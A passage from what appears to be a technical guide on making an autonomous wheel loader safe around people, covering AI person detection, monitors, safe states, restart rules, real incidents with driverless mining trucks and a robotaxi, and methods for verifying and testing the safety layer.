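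In this case, a manufacturer that multiplies the two channels' average miss rates therefore gets a combined miss rate that is ten times too low. It has to measure both channels in the same bad conditions, preferably on the same people at the same moment.

### A second sensor of a different kind

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity. Different teams can build the two redundant channels, using different training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors. A second network trained on the same images would probably learn the same gaps. Using two cameras with different networks is better, but both cameras still depend on light.

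A sensor that works on another physical principle removes more of the shared causes of failure. The Norwegian company Sonair makes an ultrasonic sensor that, according to exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), is suitable for level d. Ultrasound works in darkness, but a stockpile can block both sound and light. The loader's maker would also have to check that the sensor reaches the 13 m trigger distance. In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair advises keeping the certified safety channel independent of AI perception and not merging everything into "one fused brain". Sonair has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells such a channel, but the arithmetic supports it.

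How the machine combines the channels matters as much as how they differ. If either channel can stop the loader, a person is in danger only when both miss, but if both must agree before it stops, a miss by either one puts the person in danger. With the assumed rates, requiring agreement gives about 0.0022 dangerous misses an hour, eleven times as many as the network alone.

Designers are tempted by the second rule because it suppresses false alarms. Port Strategy's *Enhanced driving safety with AI camera for person detection* (2025) describes a warning system for mobile machines, made by the sensor maker ifm, that checks the plausibility of the AI's detections against a 3D sensor. A buyer should ask whether the system can cancel a detection that the 3D sensor does not confirm, because that would make misses more likely. A check that only adds information, such as the distance, is harmless.

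### Estimating uncertainty

A network usually attaches a score to each detection, for example 0.98 for "person". The score can be read as a probability only if engineers have calibrated it against test results, and TR 5469 warns that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Engineers can better estimate how reliable an answer is by comparing the answers of several separately trained networks, or by running one network several times with different random parts switched off. Wide disagreement suggests that the answer is unreliable.

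Detection scores cannot reveal a missed person, because the network outputs nothing to score when it misses someone. An uncertainty wrapper works outside the network and estimates its error rate from the operating conditions. In a typical design, engineers test the network under recorded conditions, such as light, rain and dust, and group the results by condition. The wrapper stores an error rate for each group, with an allowance for the limited number of tests. During operation, it measures the conditions and looks up the matching rate, whether or not the network has detected anyone.

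Under the figures assumed for the loader, thick dust is present in 5% of encounters but accounts for about half of the network's misses and practically all the cases in which both channels fail. A wrapper that recognised the dust and stopped the loader would remove nearly all the dangerous misses in the example. If dust is as common in working time as in encounters, these stops would reduce the loader's output by 5%.

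The gain depends on the dust sensor, which becomes part of the safety function, and on whether the groups include the condition that matters. If nobody thought of steam from a burst pipe, the wrapper may look up the error rate for clear daylight. TR 5469 adds that statistical error rates give no hard upper limit and hold only if the test data resemble the data in operation.

TR 5469 also suggests showing the wrapper's estimate to a person, who then judges the system's decision. That would take too long to protect the worker 15 m ahead. People can also misread a machine's caution. In one of TR 5469's examples, a driver who does not know about black ice takes over from an automated car because he cannot see why it is driving so carefully. The loader's protective layer should therefore act directly on the estimate, and its display should show why it acted.

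### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

After the first snowfall, a network trained on summer pictures faces inputs unlike any in its training data. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution, and the gradual movement of inputs away from the training data is called data drift. Tests before release cannot establish how the network behaves on them. A monitor can try to recognise unfamiliar inputs in three places:

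- In the input. The monitor compares the picture with the training data. Simple limits, for example on brightness, catch a covered lens but rarely the gaps that matter, because a picture can be normal in every single value and still show an unfamiliar scene.
- Inside the network. The monitor looks for patterns of activity that did not occur in training.
- In the output. The monitor compares the result with a known boundary or another model, for instance by checking whether a person has apparently jumped 10 m between two images.

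An image can look familiar as a whole even if the person in it does not. A worker carrying a sheet of plasterboard changes only a small part of an ordinary yard scene, but the network may misread that part. TR 5469 also notes that tiny, apparently random changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, which makes it hard to filter inputs reliably.

The monitor reduces misses, but by far less than the 200-fold improvement the network alone would need to reach the ceiling. If half of the network's misses come from unfamiliar scenes and the monitor catches 90% of these, misses fall by 45%, from one in 10,000 to one in about 18,000. At ten pictures a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one picture in 1,000 raises 36 false alarms an hour. The designer therefore has to require several flags in a row before the loader responds, and decide what it does then. Standing still is safest, but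 on the first snowy morning the loader may have to stand still until engineers have collected new pictures, retrained the network and tested it again.

### Combining several images

The loader's response time allows 0.3 seconds for detection, which is enough for three images at ten a second. Assume that the network misses a person in 5% of single images and reports one who is not there in 0.1%. If the errors in successive images were independent, two simple rules would give these results:

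| Rule for stopping | Person missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One detection in three images | 1 in 8,000 | 36 an hour |
| Two detections in three images | 1 in 140 | 1 in 28 hours |

A loader that stops 36 times an hour is unworkable, but the rule that reduces the stops to a tolerable rate misses almost 60 times as many people. Using more images would improve both figures but lengthen the separation distance.

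In practice, successive images are nearly identical, so the network's errors on them are not independent. If the network fails to detect one person in 1,000 throughout the approach, perhaps because its training data lacked examples of dark clothing against a dark wall, neither rule can do better than one miss in 1,000.

The loader's protective layer should also keep the evidence it has gathered about an object when the network changes the object's label, which the Uber car in Tempe did not do. The layer should keep tracking a moving object whatever the network calls it, and treat it as a person as long as that remains plausible.

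### What existing certificates cover

AI already monitors danger zones around circular saws, vehicles and construction machines. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes such uses as assistance functions that may later qualify as safety functions. However, in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company Invanta announced a certificate for its camera sensor NeuraSafe at safety integrity level 1 under EN 61508, and called it the first of its kind in the world. The sensor can stop a machine or prevent it from starting when it detects a person in a critical zone. The trade paper Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier.

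Level 1 allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as performance level d, so the sensor could not provide the loader's stop function by itself. Invanta did not say in its announcement how often the sensor misses people or raises false alarms, or whether the certifier assessed the network's ability to detect people or mainly the hardware and conventional software. Before relying on any such certificate, a manufacturer should check the certifier's report for the tested conditions and miss rates.

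Germany has a published test for person detection on mobile machines. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) requires the following:

| Item | Test |
|---|---|
| Machine | Stationary, on a flat surface |
| Conditions | 50 to 80,000 lux, without heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke |
| People in full view | At least 20 positions, with and without high-visibility vest and helmet |
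| People about one-third hidden | At least 10 positions, with and without vest and helmet |
| Test person | 1.5 to 1.9 m tall, standing or kneeling |
| False alarms | A cylinder about the size of an oil drum, in at least 10 positions, with and without high-visibility colours |
| Detection time | At most 300 ms, which the tester may take from the maker's documents |
| Result required | Every person detected, and no cylinder taken for a person |

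The German camera maker LUIS advertises an AI camera certified under this scheme. The test is sensible for warning a driver, but for a driverless loader it leaves out a moving machine, dust, children and the mechanic lying on the ground. The test's minimum detection range extends to 10 m from the sensor, while the loader has to begin stopping at 13 m.

Passing every trial is also limited evidence of a low miss rate. If the programme amounted to 100 independent trials, a network that missed one person in 100 would still pass them all more than a third of the time. The loader calculation assumed a miss rate 100 times lower.

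### A role for the loader's camera

Like the estimates of where people will go, a learned detector is safest when it can only make the loader more cautious. The loader's network can trigger a stop or a lower speed, for example when it recognises a kneeling worker whom the scanner's beam passes over. If the network detects nobody, the scanner still stops the loader for any object it detects on the route. This fits usage level C as long as the conventional protection is adequate without the network.

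TR 5469 contains the objection that if strict limits around AI are too simple, the machine behaves like the limiter and the AI brings no benefit. This objection is weak on the loader's travel routes, because early detection can still prevent many full stops. It is serious at the stockpile, where the scanner has to let the loader approach a solid object. If the loader relies on the network to determine whether anyone is standing in front of the pile, the network is the only protection for a worker there, and the calculated value is again 200 times the ceiling.

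The manufacturer can avoid this by keeping people out of the loading bay with a fence and an interlocked gate, and suspending the scanner's stop only while the gate is closed. It can still use the network to look for anyone who has climbed the fence. Where people must be able to walk up to the stockpile, the learned detector becomes a safety function at level A1, and the manufacturer needs evidence that the detector misses far fewer than one person in 10,000.

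## Reaching a safe state and restarting

When the example loader's runtime layer detects a person too close ahead, it brakes until the loader stands still. That usually prevents a collision, but a stationary machine can still injure people. A safe state is a condition in which the machine's risk is acceptable and stays acceptable until someone deals with the cause. A plain stop may not achieve this in four situations:

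- Raised load. Suppose the loader stops with 3 t of gravel in its bucket, 3 m above the ground. The gravel has 88 kilojoules of potential energy, almost as much as the empty loader's kinetic energy at 4 m/s. If a hydraulic hose bursts, the load may come down on anyone underneath.
- Slope. The brakes have to hold the loader against gravity for as long as it stands there, even without power.
- Haul road. A lorry driver who approaches at 8 m/s, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 23 m to stop. If the loader has stopped across the road and a stockpile hides it until the last 20 m, the lorry hits it.
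- Pinned person. If a wheel has come to rest on someone's leg, standing still prolongs the injury, but moving may make it much worse.

In car engineering, a minimal risk condition is the state that an automated car tries to reach when it can no longer drive normally, for example standing on the hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this is only the least risky state available at the time and need not be safe. Stopping in a motorway lane may be the best option and still leave the car in great danger. They list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers interfering with the controls.

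### Choosing the safe state in advance

The manufacturer can choose safe states during design as follows:

1. List the places and tasks in which the machine may have to break off its work, such as a crossing, a ramp or a half-emptied bucket.
2. For each one, list the faults that could occur there and the functions that would still work. A loader with a failed scanner cannot safely drive itself to a parking place among people.
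3. Compare the options, counting the risk of getting to each position as well as the risk of staying there until help arrives, which may take an hour.
4. Choose the option with the lowest total risk. If even that risk is unacceptable, change the operating limits so that the machine never gets into the situation. Kröger and Brettin propose the same for cars, even on roads where a car is otherwise able to drive.
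5. Specify what holds the machine in the safe state without power or software, and who may end that state.

The available options form a ladder from the mildest response to the most drastic:

| Response | Example for the loader | What must still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Rain begins | Sensors, steering, brakes | Does not help if the sensors are blind |
| Keep away | People gather on the planned route | The same, and a clear alternative route | There may be people on the other route too |
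| Finish and hold | The radio link fails on a crossing | The same, and the position measurement | The loader keeps moving although something is wrong |
| Stop | A person is 13 m ahead | Brakes | Leaves the loader wherever it happens to be |
| Cut power | Smoke comes from the battery | Spring brakes, valves that lock the bucket | Switches off the sensors, lights and radio |

A more drastic response can be more dangerous. For example, cutting a loader's power on a haul road at night makes the loader harder to see. But if a person is within the stopping distance, the protective stop has to override "finish and hold", even if it leaves the machine in a bad position.

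The rules on stopping in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation apply to the bucket and lifting arms, but not to travel. After a normal stop, the energy supply to the drives that move these parts must be cut off. If the work requires keeping the supply on, for example to hold a load, the control system must monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements. These could include lowering the bucket, unless someone may be lying under it.

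### The loader on a ramp

The loader's specification covers only a level yard. Suppose the yard's operator now wants the loader to carry gravel down a ramp with a 10% gradient, which is steep but realistic. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* gives a gradient of 8 to 10% for the ramp where a haul truck driver lost control in a fatal accident in Western Australia in 2018.

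On a 10% slope, gravity pulls the loader downhill at about 0.98 m/s². If the loader's braking rates are the same with a load, the following remains:

| Ground | Braking on the level | Braking downhill | Braking distance from 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 m/s² | 1.02 m/s² | 4.4 m |
| Wet | 1 m/s² | 0.02 m/s² | Roughly 200 m |

On the dry ramp, the loader brakes about as well as on wet level ground. At 3 m/s it needs 12.4 m of separation from a walking person, so the 13 m trigger is still adequate. On the wet ramp, the loader can barely stop, and its tyres can barely hold it once it has stopped. No position on the wet ramp is a safe state, so the manufacturer has to exclude the ramp in wet weather and make the loader wait on level ground at the top.

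Rain can also start while the loader is on the ramp. The least bad response is then to roll slowly to level ground at the bottom, because stopping might start a slide. The operator therefore has to keep people and vehicles off the ramp whenever the loader is on it. The other responses on a dry ramp could be:

| Event | Response | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Person 13 m ahead | Stop | Loader stands with spring brakes applied and bucket low |
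| Radio link fails | Finish and hold | Loader waits on level ground at the bottom |
| Scanner fails | Stop | Loader stands on the ramp until someone has chocked the wheels |
| Power fails | Spring brakes and bucket valves act by themselves | The same |
| Possible contact with a person | Stop, with no further movement of wheels or bucket | Loader stands until rescuers decide what to move |

A collision at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia in March 2019 shows that slipping is a real danger for driverless machines. According to BHP's account, which the state's mine safety director relayed in AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, an unloaded autonomous truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. Mining Technology reports that the unloaded truck was travelling at 14 km/h, about the example loader's top speed, and that nobody was injured. The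 state's 2015 code of practice addressed heavy rain only through a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather. The regulator told Fully Loaded, a transport magazine, that it is critical to verify local conditions. These early statements are not the findings of a finished investigation, so they do not show whether the truck's control system could have detected the slippery road in time.

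### Losing the connection or the power

Section 1.2.6 of Annex III covers the loss of power or of a network connection, its return and its fluctuation. None of these may lead to a hazardous situation. For the loader, the section's main points mean:

- The loader must not start unexpectedly. When the radio link returns, it stays where it is until someone authorises a restart.
- Its settings must not change in an uncontrolled way. For example, it must not come back from a power cut with the speed limit for dry ground as its default.
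- A stop command that has already been given must still take effect, so it has to survive a restart of the computer.
- Nothing the loader holds may fall. Valves on the lifting cylinders have to close when the power fails.
- Protective devices must stay fully effective or trigger a stop. A scanner that is still starting up is not fully effective.

A steering failure must not affect safety, so the separation distance has to allow for a loader that can brake but not steer.

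It is less clear whether the loader may finish and hold after losing its connection. Section 3.2.4 prohibits the machine from operating when its supervisory function is not active. On a strict reading, that rules out even 40 m of travel to the bottom of the ramp. The manufacturer could argue that moving to a safe position is part of shutting down, and that an immediate stop on the ramp could create a hazard that section 1.2.6 prohibits. Annex III does not settle the conflict. The manufacturer can largely avoid it by fitting a second, independent radio link and letting the loader enter the ramp only when both links work.

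### Who may restart the machine

Under section 1.2.3, a machine may start, or restart after any stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. There are two exceptions for restarts: someone may use another control, or a machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention. Either is allowed only if it does not lead to a hazardous situation.

Whoever starts the machine must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get away or prevent the start. For mobile machinery, this warning requirement applies only to reversing. Sounding a horn before a loader moves forward is voluntary under this rule, but it is inexpensive and may prevent an injury.

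Two incidents in Australia, where EU law does not apply, show how an automatic restart can go wrong. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), by Western Australia's mining regulator at the time, reconstructs a near miss with two driverless haul trucks:

1. A communications trailer failed, and the two trucks stopped.
2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume by themselves. They sent two operators to drive the trucks away manually.
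3. The trucks were in fact still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system kept a safety zone around each of those vehicles.
4. As the operators were about to board, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles. Its safety zone disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command.
5. Each truck sounded its horn twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

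The operators had not noticed the lights that indicated the trucks' mode, and earlier communication problems may have made them less wary. DMIRS called for clear definitions of the safe states in which people may approach a truck, and for those states to be recognisable in the field. A lamp alone would not have been enough for operators who did not look at it. For the loader, a key switch on its side that disconnects the drive and bucket is a better solution. The mechanic takes the key, and neither the supervisor nor the software can restart the loader without it.

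In August 2023, a driverless truck at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland damaged an excavator's arm when it restarted just after its connection returned, but nobody was injured. According to *Incident periodical* (2023) from RSHQ, the state's mining safety regulator, the excavator operator had lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab during the outage. The operator was on the way back to the cab when the truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The chief inspector said in Australia's Mining Monthly's *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* that the equipment had no defects. The restart procedure was therefore inadequate. RSHQ asked mines whether an alarm sounds before start-up and whether the control room must first speak to every operator in the area.

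### Moving on after a collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the taxi's front wheel ran over her and the taxi stopped with her underneath. A split second later, it began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. It dragged her 20 feet (6 m) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. It might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). She survived with severe injuries. The taxi was a road vehicle, so it was outside the scope of machinery law.

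Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the causes. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent reported that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her and got the taxi's own position wrong. Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the defect could make a vehicle try to pull over after a collision when it should have remained stationary.

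The software misjudged what had happened, so a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk injured someone further. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian could have avoided the dragging. Confirmation would have helped only if the remote operator had known that someone was under the car. A car that waits after every minor bump would also block traffic and might cause collisions. Waiting is less of a problem in a private yard, where the operator can stop the other vehicles. The loader should therefore stay still after any possible contact until someone has looked underneath it.

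Annex III also requires the manufacturer's instructions to explain how to proceed after an accident and to describe the means for the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". For the loader, these means could be a hand pump that raises the bucket without engine power, together with marked points for a lifting jack.

A machine may also fail to stop because it does not register a collision. NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reports the investigation of one such case at the Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia. A bulldozer reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with an operator on board, pushed it about 1.5 m sideways and then hit it several more times while trying to reach its programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, and only because its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The bulldozer's remote operator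 was dealing with a fault on another bulldozer. The excavator's operator could not at first reach the control room by radio. He was not injured.

The mine then installed a system that stops any bulldozer that comes within 20 m of the excavator. A bulldozer stopped inside that limit cannot leave without breaking it, so the system allows a manual override for 30 seconds. The loader would need a similar override, with a low speed limit and a person on site who can see the whole machine. Workers who enter the bulldozers' area now also carry a device that stops every bulldozer within 400 m.

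### What the supervisor does after a stop

After a stop, the supervisor has to find out whether anyone is hurt, warn other traffic if necessary, and then choose whether to leave the loader where it is, move it to a safe position, restart it or send someone to it. If the loader has reached a good safe state, this choice can wait ten minutes. If it is standing across a haul road, the supervisor is under time pressure again.

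Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely in this work, although they expect fewer with experience. One reason for the errors is that the operator depends mainly on data from the stranded vehicle. If mud has covered the loader's scanner and cameras, the supervisor cannot use them to see the area around it, so separate yard cameras are worth their cost.

For a sound decision, the loader should send the following:

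| Information | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Cause of the stop and the function that triggered it | Treating a possible contact as a false alarm |
| Recording of the last 30 seconds before the stop | Overlooking a person who has since disappeared from view |
| Live pictures of all sides, with blind spots marked | Taking an area that no camera covers for an empty one |
| Measured speed, brake state, slope and bucket height | Believing that a command has worked when it has not |
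| Faults found and functions still available | Ordering a move that the brakes cannot support |
| Conditions under which the loader would move again | Sending a mechanic to a loader that is only waiting |
| Age of each item | Deciding on the basis of an old picture |

The measured speed is necessary because sending a command does not prove that the machine has obeyed it. RSHQ's *Uncontrolled movement of remote-controlled mining equipment* (2023) describes machines in underground coal mines that briefly kept operating when they should have stopped, because controls on the remote had stuck.

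Even a supervisor with complete data from the machine can give a dangerous order. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a control room operator who directed a driverless truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not expect the turn. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not prevent the collision, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. The loader's supervisor should therefore be able to send it only to holding places that are also marked in the yard.

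### Whether the machine can restart itself

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose dividing the work by function, with full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing a power grid within milliseconds, and human approval before service resumes. The loader's automatic stop and supervised restart fit this division. Their proposal concerns critical infrastructure, and they argue for it without testing it.

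Kröger and Brettin consider it technically feasible for a car to check its own condition, plan its return to traffic and carry out that plan, but they expect outside help to still be necessary at least while such cars are being introduced. They worked through five of the nearly 30 causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The sessions show how varied the decisions are, but do not measure how often a machine or a person would get them wrong.

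The rules for restarting automated cars also differ. The EU lets a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone, while the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction for this. German law requires the remote operator to check manoeuvres that the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the car cannot leave the condition by itself, only a driver on site may move it.

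The best argument for automatic restarts is that supervisors who approve dozens of harmless requests will soon approve them by habit. A scanner that has monitored the area throughout the stop may be a better check than a supervisor's glance at a camera image. The main counterargument is that a machine can check only for causes its designers anticipated, and the Cruise taxi misidentified the cause of its stop.

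Neither check is enough to protect someone the sensors cannot detect. Suppose the loader stops five times a day on 250 days a year, and at one stop in 1,000 a mechanic is underneath it. An automatic restart would then endanger a mechanic 1.25 times a year, about 300 times the ceiling for performance level d. If the supervisor noticed nine of ten such mechanics, the rate would still be about 30 times the ceiling. The key switch protects the mechanic in both cases if he uses it.

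With the key switch in place, the manufacturer could divide the restarts like this:

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart the loader |
|---|---|
| Person crossed the route, and the sensors tracked them until they had left | Loader itself, after sounding the horn and waiting 5 seconds |
| Radio link failed and returned | Supervisor, after contacting everyone working in the area |
| Power failed, or a sensor stopped working for a time | Supervisor, after a self-test and a check of the area |
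| Brake fault or possible contact | Person on site |

The automatic restart would relax the current specification, which requires the supervisor's authorisation after every stop. The manufacturer must first show that the sensors track people reliably enough, because the tracking would become part of a safety function. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 8 m in the 5 seconds after the horn, but a child or someone who has fallen may not move at all, so the loader must keep checking the area during those seconds.

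## Testing whether the layer works

Before the example loader works among people, its manufacturer has to check that the runtime layer stops it in time and keeps it in a safe state. A year without an accident would be weak evidence, because the yard may have had few dangerous encounters. The manufacturer needs several methods, since each detects only some kinds of error. It makes sense to start with the cheapest, to catch a wrong formula on paper before testing in the yard.

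| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review and proof of the monitor's logic | The rules prevent contact in every case the model covers | That the model matches the yard |
| 2. Calculation of hardware failure rates | Parts should fail rarely enough | That the function is adequate or the software correct |
| 3. Fault injection | The layer reacts safely to the faults that engineers insert | How often faults occur, or what other faults would do |
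| 4. Timing measurement | How long the response takes in the tested conditions | The longest possible time |
| 5. Staged encounters with dummies | The whole chain from sensor to brake works in chosen situations | Rare misses |
| 6. Simulation | Which of thousands of situations look dangerous | That the real loader behaves the same way |
| 7. Silent running beside a human | False stops and missed people in real work | What happens after the layer intervenes |

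Simulation also helps engineers choose which encounters to stage, so in practice they go back and forth between steps 5 and 6.

### Reviewing and proving the logic

A reviewer compares the monitor's program with its specification. A proof goes further, because it covers every state that a mathematical model allows. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, illustrate the method with a robot that drives straight towards a fixed point at distance d. Its controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. It may choose any speed up to V if d is at least TV, and otherwise it has to stop. The proof has three parts:

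1. At the start, d is not negative.
2. As long as d is not negative, the robot has not driven past the point.
3. If d is not negative before a cycle, it is not negative afterwards, because the robot either stands still or covers at most TV.

The third part applies to every cycle, so the robot stays safe however long it runs. A proof for the loader must account for braking, the response time and a walking person, but has the same structure. In every cycle, the gap must be at least the distance the fallback needs. An engineer who forgot that the gap can shrink by 0.56 m between measurements could not complete the third part.

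Bohrer and colleagues then treated a robot that steers and accelerates. They proved that it obeys its speed limits on reaching each waypoint and that it can always get there. They needed the second proof because a robot that never moves would be safe but useless. The proofs took 279 and 589 manual steps in a proof program, which filled in about 280,000 more automatically. Other software turned the result into a monitor, with proofs down to the machine code.

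In a driving simulator, the monitored car had no safety violations on three courses. The monitor also checked whether the car's motion still matched the model. With automatic controllers, the failure rate of this check ranged from 4% on a slow course with tight turns to 66% on a fast course with wide curves. When the check fails, the monitor brakes, but the full guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also assumes perfect sensing and waypoints that are safe to drive to. A similar proof for the loader would not establish whether its scanner detects people.

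The manufacturer also has to check which property a proof covers. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) distinguishes several. Under passive safety, the robot never hits anything while moving. Under passive friendly safety, it also leaves others enough room to avoid it. A loader that stops just in front of an approaching lorry has only passive safety. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes an earlier method that guarantees no collisions only if the obstacles stand still, so the guarantee would not cover a person walking towards the loader.

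Even a correct proof may not describe the program that runs on the machine. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) proved properties of a simplified model of the steering and speed controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system, then recorded signals from the real program in two simulators to check whether they stayed within the model's assumptions. The simulated car reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. The loader's calculations should allow for such errors, because driving at 4.8 m/s instead of 4 m/s would increase the separation it needs on dry ground from 11 m to 13.8 m.

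Large programs are harder to prove correct than small ones, and software that interprets sensor data is usually large. *Certified Control* therefore proposes that the main controller assemble a "certificate" containing evidence, such as laser measurements, that its next action is safe. The monitor only has to check the certificate, so engineers have much less code to verify. For the loader, engineers would also have to ensure that a faulty main controller could not pass the check with old measurements.

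### Calculating hardware failure rates

Engineers calculate the failure rates of hardware because measuring them on the finished machine would take too long. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million hours, the loader must run until that chance falls to 5%:

t = −ln(0.05) / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million hours

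Running about 3 million hours without a failure would take one machine 342 years day and night, or 749 years at 4,000 working hours a year. A fleet of 250 loaders, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need three years. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to 4.7 million hours. Even a layer whose true failure rate was a tenth of the limit would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours, so a good layer could fail the test by chance.

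Engineers instead add up the rates of the parts. For a part that wears with use, such as a brake valve, they start from the number of operations after which 10% of such valves have failed dangerously. If this number is 4.5 million and the loader operates the valve 20 times an hour, or 80,000 times a year, the usual formula divides 4.5 million by a tenth of the yearly operations to give a mean time to dangerous failure of 563 years. At 8,760 hours a year, that is a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, the figure assumed earlier for the brakes.

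The result depends on how the loader works. If a safety filter operated the valve 80 times an hour to correct the speed, the valve's dangerous failure rate would be 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With the scanner and the control unit, the chain's rate would reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for performance level d. The supplier's figures may also be too optimistic for a valve that shakes and collects dust all day. The calculation also doesn't account for whether the scanner points in the right direction.

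### Injecting faults

In fault injection testing, engineers deliberately cause faults and record whether the machine still reaches a safe state. They could unplug the loader's scanner, hold the main controller's command at full acceleration, or freeze the scanner's last reading at 20 m. The frozen reading is a harder test than the unplugged scanner because the layer keeps receiving a plausible distance and has to detect that it is out of date.

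Engineers first need runs without faults for comparison. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports tests of two driving systems in six simulated scenarios, with 50 fault-free runs of each. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within 1 m of the obstacle ahead or left its lane. None of the fault-free runs was hazardous, so it was reasonable to attribute later hazards to the faults. But for a single scenario, 50 runs without a hazard are compatible with a hazard rate of almost 6%.

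Engineers also have to decide which faults to inject. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes a campaign on a surgical robot that starts from the hazards found with STPA, the analysis of unsafe commands introduced earlier. For each hazard, software generates faults that could cause it. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) compares such guided injection with random injection:

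| | Guided by STPA | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults activated during the run | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Hazards | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per activated fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per injected fault | 23.3% | 29.0% |

Guided faults were more likely to cause a hazard once they were active, but more than a third never became active, so the random campaign produced more hazards in total. The table does not show which campaign found more kinds of hazard. A manufacturer with limited time could use guided faults to test for the hazards it knows about and random faults to look for others.

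In one scenario of the campaign, random faults led to 431 hazards but only 157 alerts, so at least 274 hazards came without a warning. If the loader's supervisor relies on alerts, the manufacturer should count unwarned hazards separately. These percentages are not accident rates, because engineers inject faults far more often than faults occur in normal work.

### Measuring the response time

Engineers should measure the response time on the complete loader, from the moment a target becomes detectable until the brakes act. They could drop a screen that hides a dummy and use a high-speed camera to film both the screen and a lamp wired to the brake pressure sensor. The tests have to include bad conditions, such as a busy route planner and cold hydraulic oil.

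The average response time is of little use here. If engineers take 59 independent measurements, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all response times are shorter than the longest one measured. To cover 99.9% of response times with the same confidence, they need 2,995 measurements.

Suppose the response time has grown from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. At 4 m/s on dry ground, the loader needs 0.3 × 5.6 = 1.7 m more separation, or 12.7 m instead of 11, which is still within the 13 m trigger distance. On wet ground at 3 m/s, the distance needed rises from 12.6 to 14 m, and the loader stops about 2 cm from the person. It would still pass a test that recorded only whether it hit the dummy.

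### Choosing encounters that stress the layer

Most encounters in a yard are easy for the layer, so testers should look for those with little to spare. They can take them from the edges of the operating limits, the unsafe cases found with STPA, and reports of near misses. They should also calculate the expected result of each test beforehand. With the 13 m trigger, the example loader should do the following:

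| Encounter | What it stresses | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the loader, dry ground, 4 m/s | Top speed | Loader stops 3 m away |
| Person walks towards the loader, wet ground, 3 m/s | Weakest braking | Loader stops 1.4 m away |
| Person steps out 8 m ahead, dry ground, 3 m/s | Blocked view | Loader stops about 1 m away |
| Person runs towards the loader at 3 m/s, dry ground, 4 m/s | Faster than the assumed walking speed | Loader makes contact at 0.3 m/s |

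If the loader stopped 0.5 m from the dummy on wet ground instead of 1.4 m, testers would know something was wrong even though the loader had not hit the dummy. The test with a running person is outside the operating limits, but it shows how quickly protection weakens beyond them.

Software can search for dangerous encounters that nobody has thought of. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020) describes such a search on a simulated robot cell with planted flaws. One case had a scanner field that was too narrow, another had a robot elbow that reached into a maintenance bay, and a third had a missing section of fence. The search counted as unsuccessful if it did not find the hazard within 200 simulated episodes.

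Planting a flaw is also a good way to check a test programme. The loader's testers could secretly move the trigger from 13 m to 8 m and see whether the programme detects the change. A programme that uses only stationary dummies would not detect it.

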